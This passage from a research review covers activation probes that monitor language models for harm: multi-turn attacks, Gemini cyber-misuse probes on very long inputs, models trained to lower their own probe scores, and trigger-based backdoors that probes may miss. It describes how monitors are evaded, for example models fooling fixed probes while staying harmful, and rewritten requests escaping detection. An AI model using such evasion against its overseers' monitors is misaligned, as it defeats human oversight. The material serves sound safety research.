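All the probes above were fitted to single requests, but harm can also emerge over several messages. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, fitted difference-in-means directions to conversations of up to ten turns with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, especially in the middle and late layers. They were easiest to separate when the model received the whole conversation and generally harder to separate when it received only the latest message.

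The label describes where a conversation was heading, so the first messages may have contained nothing harmful for the probes to detect. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that harmful intent becomes more explicit later. If so, a monitor that reads each message alone lacks the information it needs, and a different boundary wouldn't help.

Three automated methods produced the harmful conversations. Directions fitted to conversations from different methods had low to moderate cosine similarity but worked moderately well on one another's conversations. Husieva and Alvarez take this as evidence of several paths through a broader harmful subspace. However, each method has its own conversational style, and a direction fitted to its conversations probably captures some of that style. The study didn't intervene on the activations, so it can't show which part of a direction the models use.

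### Very long inputs and the Gemini probes

The most detailed study of probes for a commercial model is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team built detectors for requests that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the detectors on short inputs and tested them on inputs averaging over 900,000 tokens, most of which were ordinary code.

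The designs differ mainly in how they combine token scores. A linear probe averages them. A moving-average version of this probe gives more weight to recent tokens and reports the highest average reached. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, and MultiMax probes take the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. The rolling design computes a learned weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, produced another design.

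The overall error in the table combines errors on long inputs with errors on several other tests. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Harmful long inputs missed | False alarms on long inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
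| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails when a short harmful passage sits in a long input, because the ordinary text outweighs it. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 899,900 others score −1, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 if there were no harmful tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer harmless input has more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token input and 59% for a 900,000-token input.

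Geometry probably doesn't explain this failure, because both linear detectors use a single direction, and changing how they combine token scores cut the share of long inputs they missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The rolling design kept most of this improvement with far fewer false alarms. Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

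The rolling probe also missed 26% of harmful conversations and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the inputs reduced these rates to 14% and 21%, but running it on every input costs over 10,000 times as much as running the probe.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe and the language model by giving the probe two thresholds. Inputs below the lower threshold pass, inputs above the upper one count as harmful, and the language model classifies the rest. In the invented example, thresholds of 4 and 8 would pass the request scoring 3, flag the one scoring 9, and send the middle two to the language model. The combination sent about 8% of inputs to the language model and had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars overlap. Google has used the study's findings to deploy probes against cyber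 misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Training a model against its monitor

A more demanding test is to train the model to lower its own probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B variant that no longer refuses. It used two detectors, a linear probe and a 16-facet polytope over nonlinear features that resembles the Safety Polytope. Before training, the two detectors distinguished harmful from harmless answers about equally well.

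When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the models soon learned to satisfy them completely, but their answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The fixed polytope failed in the same way as the fixed linear probe, so its more complex boundary gave no protection.

Training had moved the harmful answers' activations across the fixed boundaries, but newly fitted probes could still detect them. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues removed the directions used by their first set of probes, a second set still worked.

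Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. The updated polytope reduced it more than the updated linear probe did, at a similar level of general ability. This could be because 16 conditions are harder for a model to evade than one, whatever shape harmfulness has in its representations. A parallel experiment on honesty supports this explanation, since having several conditions seems to have mattered more than curvature. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope made from ordinary linear probes.

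The models became less harmful, but they explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. They often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request instead, for instance by answering a question about a bomb with a harmless recipe.

New linear probes still distinguished harmful from harmless answers after training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before. The researchers tested the probes on fixed, labelled answers from the same dataset they used to fit them. The results show that the trained models still represent harmful text differently from harmless text when they process it, but they are weaker evidence that a monitor would catch a model trying to disguise its own harmful output.

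### Whether more flexible probes generalise better

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that even very flexible probes cannot detect some misaligned behaviour. The argument concerns models that behave badly on certain inputs, called triggers, rather than users who make harmful requests. It assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, pseudorandom functions also exist. These use a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient program without the key can distinguish from coin tosses.

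The second assumption is that such a function determines which inputs are triggers. Suppose a detector could predict triggers with 60% accuracy. Someone could use it to test whether a function is pseudorandom or truly random. Nobody can predict a truly random function more than half the time, so 60% accuracy would reveal that the function was pseudorandom. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so the detector can't exist. A flexible detector could memorise the triggers in its training data, but it would do no better than guessing on new inputs.

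This argument works for detectors that receive only the input. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that a model can compute its activations efficiently, but that step fails because the model has the secret key in its weights. If the model insults the user exactly when the function's output is 1, it must have computed that output by the time it starts the insult. An activation could contain the output as its first coordinate, and a linear probe with weights (1, 0, 0, …) would then detect every trigger. The theorem could still limit a probe that reads the activations before the model has computed the function, but it doesn't limit probes in general.

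In Haralambiev's experiments on Mistral 7B, probes for deceptive intent flagged 96% of cases in a model trained to be hostile on one topic, but only 21% in a model trained to justify its hostility first and 33% in the original model. The probes had learned to detect deception from the model's answers about its own conduct, and they missed hostility that came with a justification. Probes trained on examples of justified hostility might have caught it, so the result mainly shows that a probe for deception doesn't necessarily detect harmful behaviour.

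Lee and Kondor explain more precisely when flexibility should help. They prove that, under standard conditions, if two models have the same outputs, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to give the same scores after any such change. Among families built by adding and scaling a limited number of functions, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, so it includes the ball from the region account, whose boundary depends on squared distance.

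A degree-2 probe, which includes products of features, helps when a property depends on whether two features agree. On one such language task, a probe with a product term beat linear probes by 17 to 20 AUROC points in several sizes of Pythia, a family of small models. A linear probe is enough if harm only requires a dangerous topic and a harmful action to occur together. If each feature is 0 or 1, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both are present.

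Whether a request is harmful can depend on the combination of action and outcome. Causing a poisoning and preventing a rescue are both harmful, while preventing a poisoning and causing a rescue are not. If one coordinate is 1 for causing and −1 for preventing, and another is 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one, the harmful requests are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the harmless ones. A degree-2 probe could separate them using the product of the coordinates, which is −1 for the harmful requests and 1 for the harmless ones. The model may compute this product itself, in which case a linear probe would work at later layers. Comparing linear and degree-2 probes at every layer, on many such sets of four requests, would show whether this geometry ever causes a linear harm probe to fail.
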